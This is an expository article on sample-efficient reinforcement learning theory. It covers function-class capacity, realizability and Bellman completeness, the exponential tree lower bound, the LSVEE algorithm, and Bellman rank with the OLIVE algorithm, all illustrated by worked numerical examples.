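# Bellman rank and function-class complexity in sample-efficient reinforcement learning

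## The learning problem and what counts as sample-efficient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, takes actions in an environment whose workings it does not know, receives rewards, and uses what it has seen to act better later. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis, lists the game of Go, robotic manipulation and reasoning in large language models among the field's successes.

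Trials take time and money, so theorists ask how many a learner needs. In a small environment, it can try every action in every situation and keep a table of the results. The minimum number of trials needed then grows in proportion to the number of situations times the number of actions, according to Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This approach is unworkable when situations are images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, so a learner will almost never see the same one twice.

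So the learner has to generalise. It starts with a set of candidate functions and uses data from the situations it has met to choose one that also works in the others. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, there is a settled theory that the number of examples needed depends on how rich the candidate set is and not on the number of possible inputs. Lower bounds from 2016 rule out the direct analogue for reinforcement learning. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced a quantity called Bellman rank, an early and influential proposal for what to consider besides the richness of the candidate set.

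### Episodes, values and the Bellman equation

The agent interacts with its environment in *episodes* of H steps. At each step it sees a *context* (whatever it can observe), picks one of K actions and receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule that maps contexts to actions, and its *value* is the expected total reward of an episode when the agent follows it. Throughout, rewards are non-negative and add up to at most 1 per episode.

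In an example environment with H = 2 and K = 2, every episode begins in a context named "start" and moves to u or v.

| Context | Action | Reward now | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | 0.2 | u, for certain | 0.4 |
| start | right | 0 | v with probability 3/4, u with probability 1/4 | 0.65 |
| u | left | 0 | end | 0 |
| u | right | 0.2 | end | 0.2 |
| v | left | 0.1 | end | 0.1 |
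| v | right | 0.8 | end | 0.8 |

The last column is the *optimal action-value function* Q*: the expected future reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. At the second step it equals the reward. At the first step it obeys the *Bellman equation*

Q*(x, a) = E[ r + max over a′ of Q*(x′, a′) ],

where x′ is the next context. For "right" at the start this gives 0 + ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.65. The *greedy policy* of a function picks, in each context, the action with the highest predicted value. The greedy policy of Q* goes right twice and earns 0.65, which is optimal, while an agent that chases the immediate 0.2 ends up with 0.4.

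The right-hand side of the equation is defined for any function f in place of Q*. The result, written Bf, is called the *Bellman backup* of f. It is the reward plus the best value that f predicts one step later, averaged over the environment's randomness. Q* is the function that equals its own backup. Computing Bf requires knowledge of the environment that the learner doesn't have.

### Contextual decision processes

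Jiang and colleagues defined a *contextual decision process* (CDP) to cover most of the settings that people study. A CDP consists of a set of contexts, a set of actions, a horizon H and a description of the system. The description gives a distribution for the first context and a rule that maps the history of the episode (all contexts, actions and rewards so far) to a distribution over the next reward and the next context. The definition doesn't limit the number of contexts, and it allows the future to depend on the whole history rather than only the current context.

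Two standard models are special cases of CDPs. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent sees a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is a CDP whose context is the state together with the step number. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden and the agent gets only an observation with partial information about it, such as a camera image that partly reveals a robot's location. The context can then be the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, which contains all the information the agent could use, so a policy that depends only on this context can still be optimal.

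Using the full history as the context makes the number of contexts very large. With ten possible observations and two actions, there are 10^10 × 2^9 histories by the tenth step, about five trillion, even without counting rewards. A short window, such as the last four frames of an Atari game, gives fewer contexts and is also a CDP, though it may leave out something that matters. Because the full history always works as a context, one can assume that the current context determines the probabilities of what comes next, so Q* is well defined in a CDP, as in an MDP.

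### The function class, and two assumptions about it

The learner receives a *function class* F, a set of N candidates for Q*. The *capacity* of the class is log N. Most classes used in practice are infinite, such as neural networks with real-valued weights. For those, capacity is measured with a covering number (how many functions it takes to approximate all the others) or a relative of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Jiang and colleagues point out that these measures can replace N because it enters their analysis only through bounds on estimation error. Assuming a finite class keeps the arithmetic simple and loses little of substance.

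*Realizability* is the assumption that F contains Q*. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, distinguish this from two other versions, in which the learner has a class of models that contains the true environment, or a class of policies that contains an optimal one. A model determines its Q*, and Q* determines a greedy policy, so the model version is the strongest of the three assumptions and the policy version is the weakest.

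*Bellman completeness* is a stronger condition, requiring that for every f in F, the backup Bf also lies in F. It matters when a learner fits a value function from data. In each round of fitted Q-iteration, a common method, the learner starts with a current guess f, labels each observed context and action with the reward plus the best value that f predicts at the next context, and fits a new function to those labels by least squares. The function that predicts the labels best is Bf. Each round is therefore a regression problem with Bf as the true answer, and completeness means that all of these regressions are realizable. According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), the assumption goes back to a 2008 analysis by Munos and Szepesvári, who needed it to control how errors build up from round to round.

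Skipping the rounds and choosing the f that best fits its own labels can select the wrong function. Chen and Jiang (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, even with unlimited data, the squared gap between f and its labels includes an extra term, the variance of f's prediction at the random next context. In the two-step environment, suppose the data come from going right twice. Q* predicts 0.65 at the start, where the labels are 0.8 or 0.2 depending on chance, so its expected squared error is 0.0675. A function that wrongly predicts 0.75 at v, and 0.6125 at the start to match, has an error of about 0.057 at the first step and 0.002 at the second, so its total error is lower than that of Q*.

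Adding a function to F can break completeness, but it preserves realizability. Let F contain only Q*. This class is complete because Q* is its own backup. Suppose we add a function g that agrees with Q* at the start and predicts 0 everywhere at the second step. Its backup Bg predicts 0.2 for "left" and 0 for "right" at the start, and the correct rewards at u and v. Neither Q* nor g makes all these predictions, so completeness fails. Realizability still holds because Q* is in F. Chen and Jiang describe realizability as monotone in F and completeness as not monotone. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) still lists this lack of monotonicity as a major drawback of the linear version of completeness.

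Adding Bg as well repairs the example, because the backup of Bg is Q*. In general, H backups turn any function into Q*, so a class of N functions can be made complete by enlarging it to at most NH + 1 functions, which raises the capacity by only about log H. But computing which functions to add requires already knowing the environment.

### The supervised benchmark

Suppose that inputs arrive from one fixed distribution and that each of N functions has a loss between 0 and 1 on each input. How many samples does it take to estimate every function's mean loss to within ε? For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average over n samples misses the true mean by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of the N averages misses is at most N times that. Setting the product equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for n gives

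n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With a million functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 875 samples are enough. With 10^12 functions, it takes about 1,570. A million times as many candidates requires less than twice the data because the same samples can be used to test all the functions at once. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A learner that picks the function with the smallest average loss on the samples is within 2ε of the best one in the class.

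The theory of classification is nearly complete. Li notes that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that picking the best fit to the data is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### What one step of action costs

The benchmark nearly holds when the learner makes only one decision per episode. This setting is the *contextual bandit*, a CDP with H = 1. For example, a patient arrives, the doctor picks one of K treatments, and the doctor sees only the outcome of that treatment. The learner can pick actions uniformly at random. To evaluate each candidate's greedy policy, it keeps the rounds in which the random action matched the policy's choice and multiplies their rewards by K to make up for the other rounds. These estimates are unbiased and their variance is at most about K, so the bound grows by a factor of K, to the order of K log N/ε² episodes. With ten actions,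 a million functions and ε = 0.1, that is around 14,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

No algorithm does much better. *Regret* is the total reward that the learner loses over T rounds compared with the best policy. An older algorithm, Exp4, has regret of order √(TK ln N) for any finite class, which *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) describes as optimal. Setting the regret per round equal to ε and solving for T gives K ln N/ε² again. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (2012) proves that every algorithm must have regret of order √(KT ln N/ln K) on some problem, even when the class contains the true reward function. So at H = 1, capacity replaces the number of contexts, but with an extra factor of K.

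### Why longer horizons break the argument

Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed distribution, but from the second step on, the contexts the learner sees depend on its earlier actions. In the two-step environment, 875 episodes that begin with "left" would measure every candidate's average error at u quite accurately but would never visit v, where the reward of 0.8 lies. Data from one policy test the candidates only on the contexts that policy reaches. N candidates may have N different greedy policies, each with its own distribution of contexts, so the learner can no longer use one sample set for all functions, which is what made the supervised bound logarithmic.

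Random actions still work in principle, but a random sequence of H actions agrees with a given policy only once in K^H episodes on average. Reweighting therefore needs on the order of K^H log N/ε² episodes, as Li explains. With two actions and twenty steps, K^H is 1,048,576. The learner could instead run each candidate's policy separately, which takes about N/ε² episodes up to logarithmic factors, but this count is linear in N, while the benchmark is logarithmic. Neither method's episode count depends on the number of contexts, but the first is impractical when H is large and the second when N is large.

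Sometimes the exponential factor comes only from careless exploration. Foster and Rakhlin describe the "combination lock", a chain of positions in which one of two actions moves the agent forward, the other makes the reward unreachable, and only the last position gives a reward. In a lock of length twenty, random play reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. A learner that deliberately seeks out the states it knows least about solves the lock in a number of episodes polynomial in H, because the lock has only H + 2 states. The hard cases have both a long horizon and too many contexts to enumerate.

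### Three kinds of access

How the learner gets its data changes what it can hope for.

In *online* learning, the learner starts each episode from the environment's own starting distribution and sees only what its policy leads to. One sample is one episode. A *generative model* is a simulator that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action the learner asks about, so the learner can test v without having to reach it. Here one sample is a single transition. (An episode contains H transitions, but Li ignores this difference because factors polynomial in H don't matter for the question.) Even with a generative model, learning with a class of policies is not sample-efficient in the worst case.

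The third kind is *offline*, where the learner receives a fixed dataset and never acts. The data distribution is fixed, so the supervised argument applies again, but the guarantee now depends on *coverage*, or how well the data represent the contexts and actions that policies can reach. Chen and Jiang measure coverage by C, the largest ratio, over all policies and context-action pairs, of the probability that the policy reaches the pair to the pair's probability in the data. If a policy reaches a pair half the time and the data contain it once in a thousand draws, C is at least 500. Assuming completeness, they prove that fitted Q-iteration needs a number of samples proportional to C·ln(N/δ)/ε², times a power of the effective horizon. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states.

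That is very nearly the benchmark, and both of its assumptions matter. Chen and Jiang show that without limits on the dynamics, even the most favourable data distribution can't give a polynomial bound. They also conjectured that realizability could not replace completeness, and Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that realizability with good coverage is not enough, as *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration* reports.

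### The question

The rest of the theory here mostly concerns online access, where the learner is not given data with good coverage. The learner's goal is to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best. An algorithm is *sample-efficient* if the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in H, K, 1/ε, log(1/δ), the capacity log N and any structural parameter in the theorem, with no dependence on the number of contexts.

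Suppose F contains Q* and nothing else is known about the environment. When H = 1, there is a sample-efficient algorithm whose bound depends on the capacity of F instead of the number of contexts, with no structural parameter. If no such algorithm exists for longer horizons, the bound must include another quantity, which could describe the environment, F, or the two jointly. The distinction matters because the learner could in principle check a property of F alone before the first episode, but would have to assume a property of the environment.

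Jamieson, in *Lecture 15* of a University of Washington course, presents the Bellman-rank result as a bound that depends on the size of the function class and a "rank" quantity. Foster and Rakhlin sort the candidate conditions into two kinds. Some let the learner extrapolate from contexts it has seen to those it has not. The others limit how many effectively different distributions over contexts its policies can produce, which restores some of the data sharing that the supervised bound relies on.

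## 2016: why a small function class is not enough

If the learner knows only that F contains Q*, no algorithm is sample-efficient when the horizon is long. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) proved this in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, using a class whose capacity is only H log K and environments where every learner needs on the order of K^H/ε² episodes. The paper also gives an algorithm that succeeds when the environment meets further conditions.

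### One good arm

A small function class can be insufficient even at H = 1 if there are many actions. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes a problem with K actions, or "arms", where one arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The class has K functions, and the i-th function predicts 1 for arm i and 0 for every other arm. With a thousand arms, ln N is 6.9 and the VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one function.

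In the supervised version of this problem, arms are drawn at random and the learner only has to predict their payoffs. It can predict 0 every time and be wrong on one arm in a thousand. That doesn't help a learner that has to find the paying arm. Each failed try rules out one function, so the search takes about 500 tries on average. If the arms are all the numbers between 0 and 1, no finite number of tries is enough. This is why bounds for contextual bandits contain the number of arms K as well as log N, where N is the number of functions, and why the definition of "sample-efficient" has to let the number of samples grow polynomially with K.

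Noisy rewards add a factor of 1/ε² to the lower bound on samples. Suppose every arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one arm that gives 1 with probability ½ + ε. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, adapting an argument by Auer and colleagues, show that a learner with at most K/(72ε²) samples picks the wrong arm at least a third of the time on some problem of this kind.

The proof starts by running the learner where every arm is a fair coin. Its T samples are spread over K arms, so an average arm gets T/K of them. Now make arm i the good one. The learner's behaviour can change only through the rewards it gets from arm i, and each of those carries little evidence. The standard measure of evidence per sample, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 4ε² between the two coins. Pinsker's inequality converts the total evidence into a limit on how much the learner's final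 answer can change. Averaged over all choices of i, the probability of naming the right arm is at most

1/K + ½ √(8ε²T/K).

At T = K/(72ε²) the second term is 1/6 and the first is at most ½, so the total is at most 2/3. Foster and Rakhlin use a similar argument for regret. For any learner, they make the arm it tries least the best one, which gives a lower bound on regret of order √(KT).

### From K arms to K^H leaves

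With a long horizon, even a few actions per step can produce an enormous number of arms. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the environment is a tree-shaped MDP. Every context has K branches, one per action, so after H actions the agent reaches one of K^H leaves. It receives no reward until then. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one leaf that gives 1 with probability ½ + ε.

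The learner knows all of this except which leaf is special, so Q* is one of K^H functions. The function for a given leaf assigns ½ + ε to each action on the path to that leaf and ½ to every other action. F contains all of them, so realizability holds whichever leaf is special, and log N = H log K.

In each episode, the agent in effect chooses a leaf and flips its coin. It learns nothing from the contexts along the way, because they only record the actions it has just taken. The problem is exactly the bandit above with K^H arms, so the bound becomes K^H/(72ε²). The table gives the numbers for two actions and ε = 0.1. The supervised column uses the benchmark formula from the previous section with δ = 0.05.

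| Horizon H | Leaves (= N) | ln N | Samples in the supervised benchmark | Episodes that are still too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 531 | 1,422 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 878 | 1.46 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 20.8 | 1,224 | 1.49 billion |

Lengthening the horizon by ten steps adds about 350 samples to the benchmark and multiplies the number of episodes by a thousand. The last column also understates how many episodes a learner needs to succeed reliably. With a million leaves, the 1/K term in the formula is negligible, so after 1.46 million episodes at H = 20 the chance of success is at most about one in six. By the same formula, a success rate of two in three takes at least 23 million episodes.

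The benchmark holds here for average error. With 878 samples from leaves drawn at random, the learner could estimate the average error of all million functions to within 0.1. But any two of these functions disagree on only two leaves in a million, so their average errors are almost the same. The learner needs to know how well each function's own greedy policy does, and a policy visits a single leaf. Only one function in F predicts more than ½ at that leaf, so each episode tests one function out of a million.

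The lower bound also holds without noise. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) uses a binary tree in which one action at one of the last contexts gives reward 1 and everything else gives reward 0. Any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H samples to get within 0.5 of the best value with probability 0.9.

Li restates the lower bound for a learner that has a class Π of policies, under the name "No Free Lunch for RL". For some class, the number of samples is at least of order

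min{K^H, |Π|, |X|K}/ε²,

where |X| is the number of contexts, and this holds even with a generative model. Each of the three terms is the cost of a known method, up to logarithmic factors: playing random action sequences, testing every policy in turn, and treating every context separately. In the tree the three terms are equal to within a factor of two. A simulator doesn't help because a learner that can jump straight to any leaf still has K^H leaves to check.

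### A lock whose position the agent can't see

The original construction of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is a POMDP with very few states. It is the combination lock of the previous section, with one good and one bad hidden state per step, but the agent sees only the current step number and can't tell whether it is still on the right path. For H = 20, the environment has 40 hidden states. Exponential lower bounds were known before 2016, but they typically needed many states.

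The paper draws two results from it. In Proposition 1 the learner has a class of K^H *reactive* policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. In Proposition 2 it has K^H functions of the whole history, one of which is Q*. In both cases the learner needs on the order of K^H/ε² episodes. If the context is the history, as it can be in any POMDP, the possible histories form the tree, and Proposition 2 becomes the MDP result. So a small hidden state space and realizability together aren't enough for sample-efficient learning.

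### Completeness does not help

One might expect Bellman completeness to rule out the tree, but a direct calculation shows that it doesn't.

Steier defines completeness step by step, requiring the class for step h to contain the backup of any function in the class for step h + 1. Let the class for step h contain one function for each sequence of h actions. That function predicts ½ + ε for the context and action that complete the sequence, and ½ for every other context and action at that step.

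The class is complete whichever leaf is special. Consider the function at step h + 1 for some sequence a₁, …, a_{h+1}. Its maximum over actions is ½ + ε in the context that a₁, …, a_h leads to, and ½ in every other context. Step h gives no reward and its transitions are deterministic, so the backup is ½ + ε for the context and action that complete a₁, …, a_h, and ½ elsewhere. That function is in the class for step h. At the last step, the backup is the expected reward, which is ½ + ε at the special leaf and ½ at the others, and the class has a function for every leaf.

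To satisfy the definition for whole functions, the learner must be able to combine any function for step 1 with any function for step 2, and so on, which gives K^(H(H+1)/2) combinations. With K = 2 and H = 20, ln N rises from 14 to 146 and the supervised benchmark to about 7,500 samples, still far below a million. The function class in the binary-tree theorem of *Bilinear Classes* is also Bellman-complete.

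Completeness helps a learner fit functions to data, but it doesn't ensure that the data cover the states the learner needs to see. The offline bound of Chen and Jiang also contains the coverage ratio C. In the tree, any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most K^−H, and some policy always reaches that leaf. So C is at least K^H, and the bound is exponential in H here too.

### What makes learning possible: LSVEE

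The positive result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is an algorithm called Least Squares Value Elimination by Exploration (LSVEE). It assumes that the environment has at most M hidden states at each step. Elsewhere M stands for the Bellman rank, which Jiang and colleagues show is at most the number of hidden states in this model. Each hidden state produces contexts at random, and the number of possible contexts can be infinite. For example, a robot might have only a few possible positions but get endless different camera images from each.

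There are three more assumptions: F contains Q*, transitions between hidden states are deterministic, and Q* is reactive. Reactive means that Q* depends only on the current context and action, so if two hidden states can produce the same context, Q* must be the same in both. Reactivity holds whenever every context reveals its hidden state, even if the learner doesn't know which contexts belong together. The hidden lock violates reactivity, because its good and bad states look identical but the right action is worth ½ + ε in the good state and ½ in the bad one. The lock's transitions are deterministic, so assuming determinism alone would not exclude it.

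Because transitions are deterministic, a sequence of actions always leads to the same hidden state, and the learner can return there by repeating those actions. LSVEE searches these sequences depth-first.

1. Before going deeper along a sequence, it runs a *consensus test*. It plays the sequence many times, looks at the contexts that come up, and averages the best value that each surviving function predicts for them. If all the functions agree, it doesn't explore any further below that point.
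2. If they disagree, it explores the next actions from there in the same way.
3. Once the functions agree about every successor of a state, it takes random actions in that state and discards the functions that don't fit. A function fits if its prediction for an action is close to the reward plus its own average prediction at the successor.

Fitting functions to their own labels can favour the wrong function, as in the two-step environment of the previous section. Step 3 avoids this because LSVEE can visit the same successor repeatedly and average the predictions there, which removes almost all of the variance that causes the problem.

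After step 3 has run in a hidden state, Q* is still in the class and the surviving functions agree on that state's value. If another sequence leads to the same hidden state, the consensus test passes and the search stops there. So step 3 runs at most MH times, and there are at most MKH consensus tests. With M = 10, K = 2 and H = 20, a tree with about a million leaves needs at most 200 eliminations and 400 tests.

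The search accurately estimates the best achievable value, but it may not give a good policy. Functions can agree on the value of a state where the learner has never run step 3 and still choose bad actions there. LSVEE therefore picks a surviving function, runs its greedy policy and compares the result with the estimate. If the policy falls short, it must often reach states where step 3 hasn't run, so LSVEE searches again from the states along its path. After each failure, step 3 runs on at least one new state, so there are at most MH failures.

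The total number of episodes is at most of order

M K² H⁶ log(N/δ) log(1/δ) / ε³,

up to further logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the number of contexts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues believed it to be the first polynomial bound for infinitely many contexts without prohibitively strong assumptions.

The guarantee improves on playing random action sequences only for long horizons. With M = 10, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, H must be more than about 40. At H = 100, random play needs more than 10^15 times as many episodes. The bound is also loose in simple cases such as contextual bandits, where it gives K²/ε³ but K/ε² is possible. The extra K comes from estimating the values of successor states, and the extra 1/ε from looking for states that the algorithm hasn't covered. LSVEE may also have to go through all N functions one by one, which is far too slow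 for a rich class. The paper left open whether random transitions could be allowed.

### Is the tree a fair example?

Jiang and colleagues call the lower-bound examples "fairly pathological" and say that problems in applications are often "far more benign". *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021), whose own lower bound is for linear classes, likewise describes the earlier constructions as mostly unstructured MDPs with exponentially many states. Few practical tasks resemble searching the tree, which is essentially guessing a password. One leaf gives no information about another, and there is no feedback until the last character.

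It is fair to object that the tree is atypical, but a guarantee based only on capacity and realizability would still have to cover it, so no such guarantee can exist. The number of states is also a weaker objection than it seems, because the hidden lock needs only two per step. A guarantee for benign problems must assume a property that they have and the tree lacks.

It isn't obvious which property that should be. Suppose each correct action on the path to the special leaf gave an immediate, noiseless reward of 1/20, and actions after a mistake gave none. With K = 2 and H = 20, each episode would either complete the path or reveal the correct action at one more step, so 20 episodes would be enough. The tree would have the same contexts and F would still need a million functions, so neither the number of contexts nor the capacity of F separates the easy problem from the hard one. The visible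 combination lock has rewards as sparse as the tree's, but it is easy to learn because different action sequences lead to the same few states.

LSVEE builds on this second kind of structure, but in practice it has to learn fewer hidden states than the count M suggests. It treats two hidden states as different only if the surviving functions still disagree about one after it has learned the other, so the number it has to learn depends on F as well as on the environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested defining states through the function class as future work. Bellman rank also depends on both the function class and the environment, and for the tree it is exponential in H.

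## 2017: Bellman rank and the OLIVE algorithm

Bellman rank counts the independent ways an environment's policies can test a class of candidate functions. Jiang and colleagues presented it at ICML in 2017, along with an algorithm called OLIVE. OLIVE needs few episodes when the Bellman rank is small, the class has low capacity and Q* is in the class.

### Average Bellman error

The test is a consistency check. Take a candidate function f and a step h, and let some policy π, the *roll-in policy*, choose the actions before step h. From step h on, the agent follows the greedy policy of f. The *average Bellman error* is

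Err(f, π, h) = E[ f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) ],

the gap between the prediction of f at step h and the reward plus its prediction at step h + 1. After the last step, f counts as 0. In an MDP this is the average of f − Bf over the contexts that π reaches, where Bf is the Bellman backup and the action is the greedy one. Q* equals its own backup, so its average Bellman error is zero for every policy and every step.

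In the two-step environment with the contexts u and v, suppose F contains Q* and two wrong functions, f₁ and f₂. f₁ is the function that had lower squared error than Q*. It predicts 0.75 for going right at v and 0.6125 for going right at the start. f₂ predicts 0.7 for going right at u and 0.9 for going left at the start. Both agree with Q* everywhere else. Neither has error at the start, because the prediction there matches the reward plus the average prediction one step later. At the second step, the error depends on the roll-in policy.

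| Roll-in policy | Reaches | Error of Q* | Error of f₁ | Error of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy of f₂ (left) | u | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy policy of Q* or f₁ (right) | u with probability 1/4, v with probability 3/4 | 0 | −0.0375 | 0.125 |

The average Bellman error contains no square, so the variance that made squared error favour f₁ averages out, and Q* has an error of exactly zero. But positive and negative errors can cancel. A function that predicts too much at u and too little at v may have zero average error under one roll-in policy, in which case the learner needs a different policy to detect its errors.

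Jiang and colleagues call a function *valid* if its average Bellman error is zero at every step under the greedy policy of every function in F. Q* is valid, but other functions can be too, because the definition checks a function only at its own greedy actions. If one action always gives reward 0 and another always gives reward 1, a function that predicts 0 for both is valid as long as it breaks ties in favour of the worse action. A valid function correctly predicts the value of its own greedy policy, but that policy may be bad. OLIVE's guarantee is relative to the best greedy policy of any valid function in F, which is the optimal policy if F contains Q*. The guarantee also applies when F doesn't contain Q*, provided it contains at least one valid function.

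### The matrix and its rank

For each step h, arrange the errors in an N-by-N matrix with one row for each roll-in policy and one column for each candidate function. The *Bellman rank* M is the largest rank among these H matrices. Put another way, every policy π has a vector ν_h(π) of M numbers and every function f has a vector ξ_h(f) of M numbers, such that

Err(f, π, h) = ⟨ν_h(π), ξ_h(f)⟩.

A million-by-million matrix of rank 10 has ten rows from which one can compute all the others. The formal definition also bounds the product of the two vectors' lengths by ζ, but the results depend on ζ only logarithmically.

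In an MDP with few states, the factorisation is immediate. Let ν_h(π) be the vector of probabilities that π is in each state at step h, and let ξ_h(f) be the vector of Bellman errors of f in each state when the agent takes f's greedy action. The average error is the inner product of these two vectors, so the Bellman rank is at most the number of states, whatever F contains. In the example, ν is (1, 0) for going left and (1/4, 3/4) for going right, while ξ is (0, −0.05) for f₁ and (0.5, 0) for f₂. Their inner products give the table above, which has rank 2. The probabilities sum to 1 and each error is at most 2 in size, so ζ = 2√M is large enough.

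### Other environments with low rank

Jiang and colleagues prove similar bounds for several well-studied models.

| Environment | Candidate functions | Bellman rank at most |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with few states | any | number of states |
| Low-rank MDP | any | rank of the transition matrix |
| POMDP | reactive | number of hidden states |
| Predictive state representation of linear dimension L | reactive | LK |
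| Linear quadratic regulator with d state variables | quadratic values, linear policies | d² + 1 |

In a *low-rank MDP*, which can have any number of states, the current state and action determine the probabilities of M hidden values, and the hidden value then determines the probabilities of the next state. The tabular proof still works if the hidden value replaces the state. The vector ν lists the probability of each hidden value under the roll-in policy, and ξ lists f's average error given each hidden value.

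The same substitution works for a POMDP with reactive functions, which depend only on the current observation. Given the hidden state, the observation, the greedy action of f, the reward and the next observation don't depend on how the agent got there. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid that sees only camera images has 100 positions, so the rank is at most 100 no matter how many images the camera can produce. The learner doesn't need to identify the hidden states or even know how many there are.

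This proof fails for functions of the whole history, because the history in a given hidden state depends on how the agent got there. With such functions, the hidden combination lock from 2016 becomes the tree, whose rank is exponential in H. With reactive functions, the lock's rank is at most 2, but Q* is no longer in the class. Low rank helps only if F contains a good valid function, and the valid reactive functions for the lock all belong to policies worth ½, so a learner can match the best of them without finding the good path.

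A *predictive state representation* (PSR) describes a partially observed system using the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states. Its linear dimension L is the rank of the matrix of those probabilities, with a row for each possible future and a column for each possible past. L is at most the number of hidden states in an equivalent POMDP. The factor K appears because the vector for a roll-in policy must also include the last action.

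A *linear quadratic regulator* is a control problem where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. With d state variables, the roll-in policy affects the average Bellman error only through the d² average products of pairs of state variables, and a constant term adds one more dimension, so the Bellman rank is at most d² + 1. OLIVE doesn't apply directly to this problem because the actions are continuous. A POMDP with few distinct observations can also have a low rank, even with arbitrarily many hidden states. With reactive functions, ten observations, two actions and two possible rewards, the bound is 10² × 2 × 2 = 400.

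OLIVE was the first sample-efficient algorithm for low-rank MDPs and PSRs. For reactive POMDPs, it removed the 2016 LSVEE algorithm's requirement that transitions be deterministic.

### The rank of the tree

The tree with K = 2 and H = 3 has eight leaves, so F has eight functions, each with a greedy policy that leads to a different leaf. The leaves are labeled by their paths, from LLL to RRR. Every function breaks ties by going left, and the good leaf is RRR.

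All errors at steps 1 and 2 are zero, because a function's prediction stays the same from one step to the next when the agent follows that function's greedy policy. At step 3, a function for a wrong leaf has an error in the context just above that leaf, where it predicts ½ + ε but the reward averages ½. In the other three contexts, its greedy policy goes left and it correctly predicts ½. The table gives the error matrix at step 3, with the functions in the columns.

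| Context that the policy reaches | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | ε | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 0 | 0 | ε | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | ε | 0 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0 |

Two of the eight policies reach each context, so every row appears twice in the full 8-by-8 matrix. No two of the four distinct rows are nonzero in the same column, so they are linearly independent and the rank is 4. The same argument gives a rank of K^(H−1) for any K and H, which is 524,288 when K = 2 and H = 20.

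The tree is hard because the entries outside the diagonal blocks are zero. A policy that reaches LL gives no information about functions whose leaves lie under LR, RL or RR, so the learner has to visit every context. The visible combination lock of the same length has a function class of the same capacity, with about a million candidates, one per combination. But it has only 22 states, so its Bellman rank is at most 22.

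### OLIVE step by step

OLIVE stands for Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination. The algorithm first collects the initial contexts of some episodes and computes the average value that each f in F predicts at these contexts. It then repeats the following steps.

1. **Optimistic choice.** Among the surviving functions, it picks the one that predicts the highest value at the start. Call this function f and its greedy policy π.
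2. **Check.** It runs π and estimates the average Bellman error of f at each step, with π itself as the roll-in policy. If the errors add up to at most 5ε/8, it stops and outputs π.
3. **Elimination.** Otherwise it picks a step h where the error is at least 5ε/(8H). It runs π again, but takes a uniformly random action at step h. From this one batch of episodes it estimates the error of every surviving function at step h, and discards those whose estimate is further from zero than φ = ε/(12H√M).

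In step 3, OLIVE reweights the episodes as in contextual bandits. Only one action per episode is random, so the reweighting multiplies the number of episodes needed by K rather than K^H. A single batch fills in a whole row of the error matrix because OLIVE evaluates all N functions on the same data, as in supervised learning.

In the two-step environment, the predicted starting values are 0.9 for f₂, 0.65 for Q* and 0.6125 for f₁. OLIVE picks f₂, goes left and earns 0.4 instead of the predicted 0.9. The check finds an error of 0.5 at the second step, so OLIVE eliminates f₂ but keeps f₁, which makes no mistake at u. OLIVE then picks Q*, earns the predicted 0.65 and stops. It doesn't need to detect the error in f₁ to find the optimal policy.

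### Why it stops with a good policy

The proof starts from an identity. Let V_f be the value that f predicts for the start, and let V^π be the true value of its greedy policy π. Then

V_f − V^π = Err(f, π, 1) + … + Err(f, π, H).

The identity follows from summing f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) over the steps of an episode under π, then averaging over episodes. Every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so each episode's sum is f(x₁, a₁) minus the total reward. For f₂, the identity is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0 + 0.5. Many older results only bound the loss of a greedy policy by the errors of its value function, and the bounds can be loose. This identity is exact because it compares V_f with π's expected total reward instead of with the optimal value.

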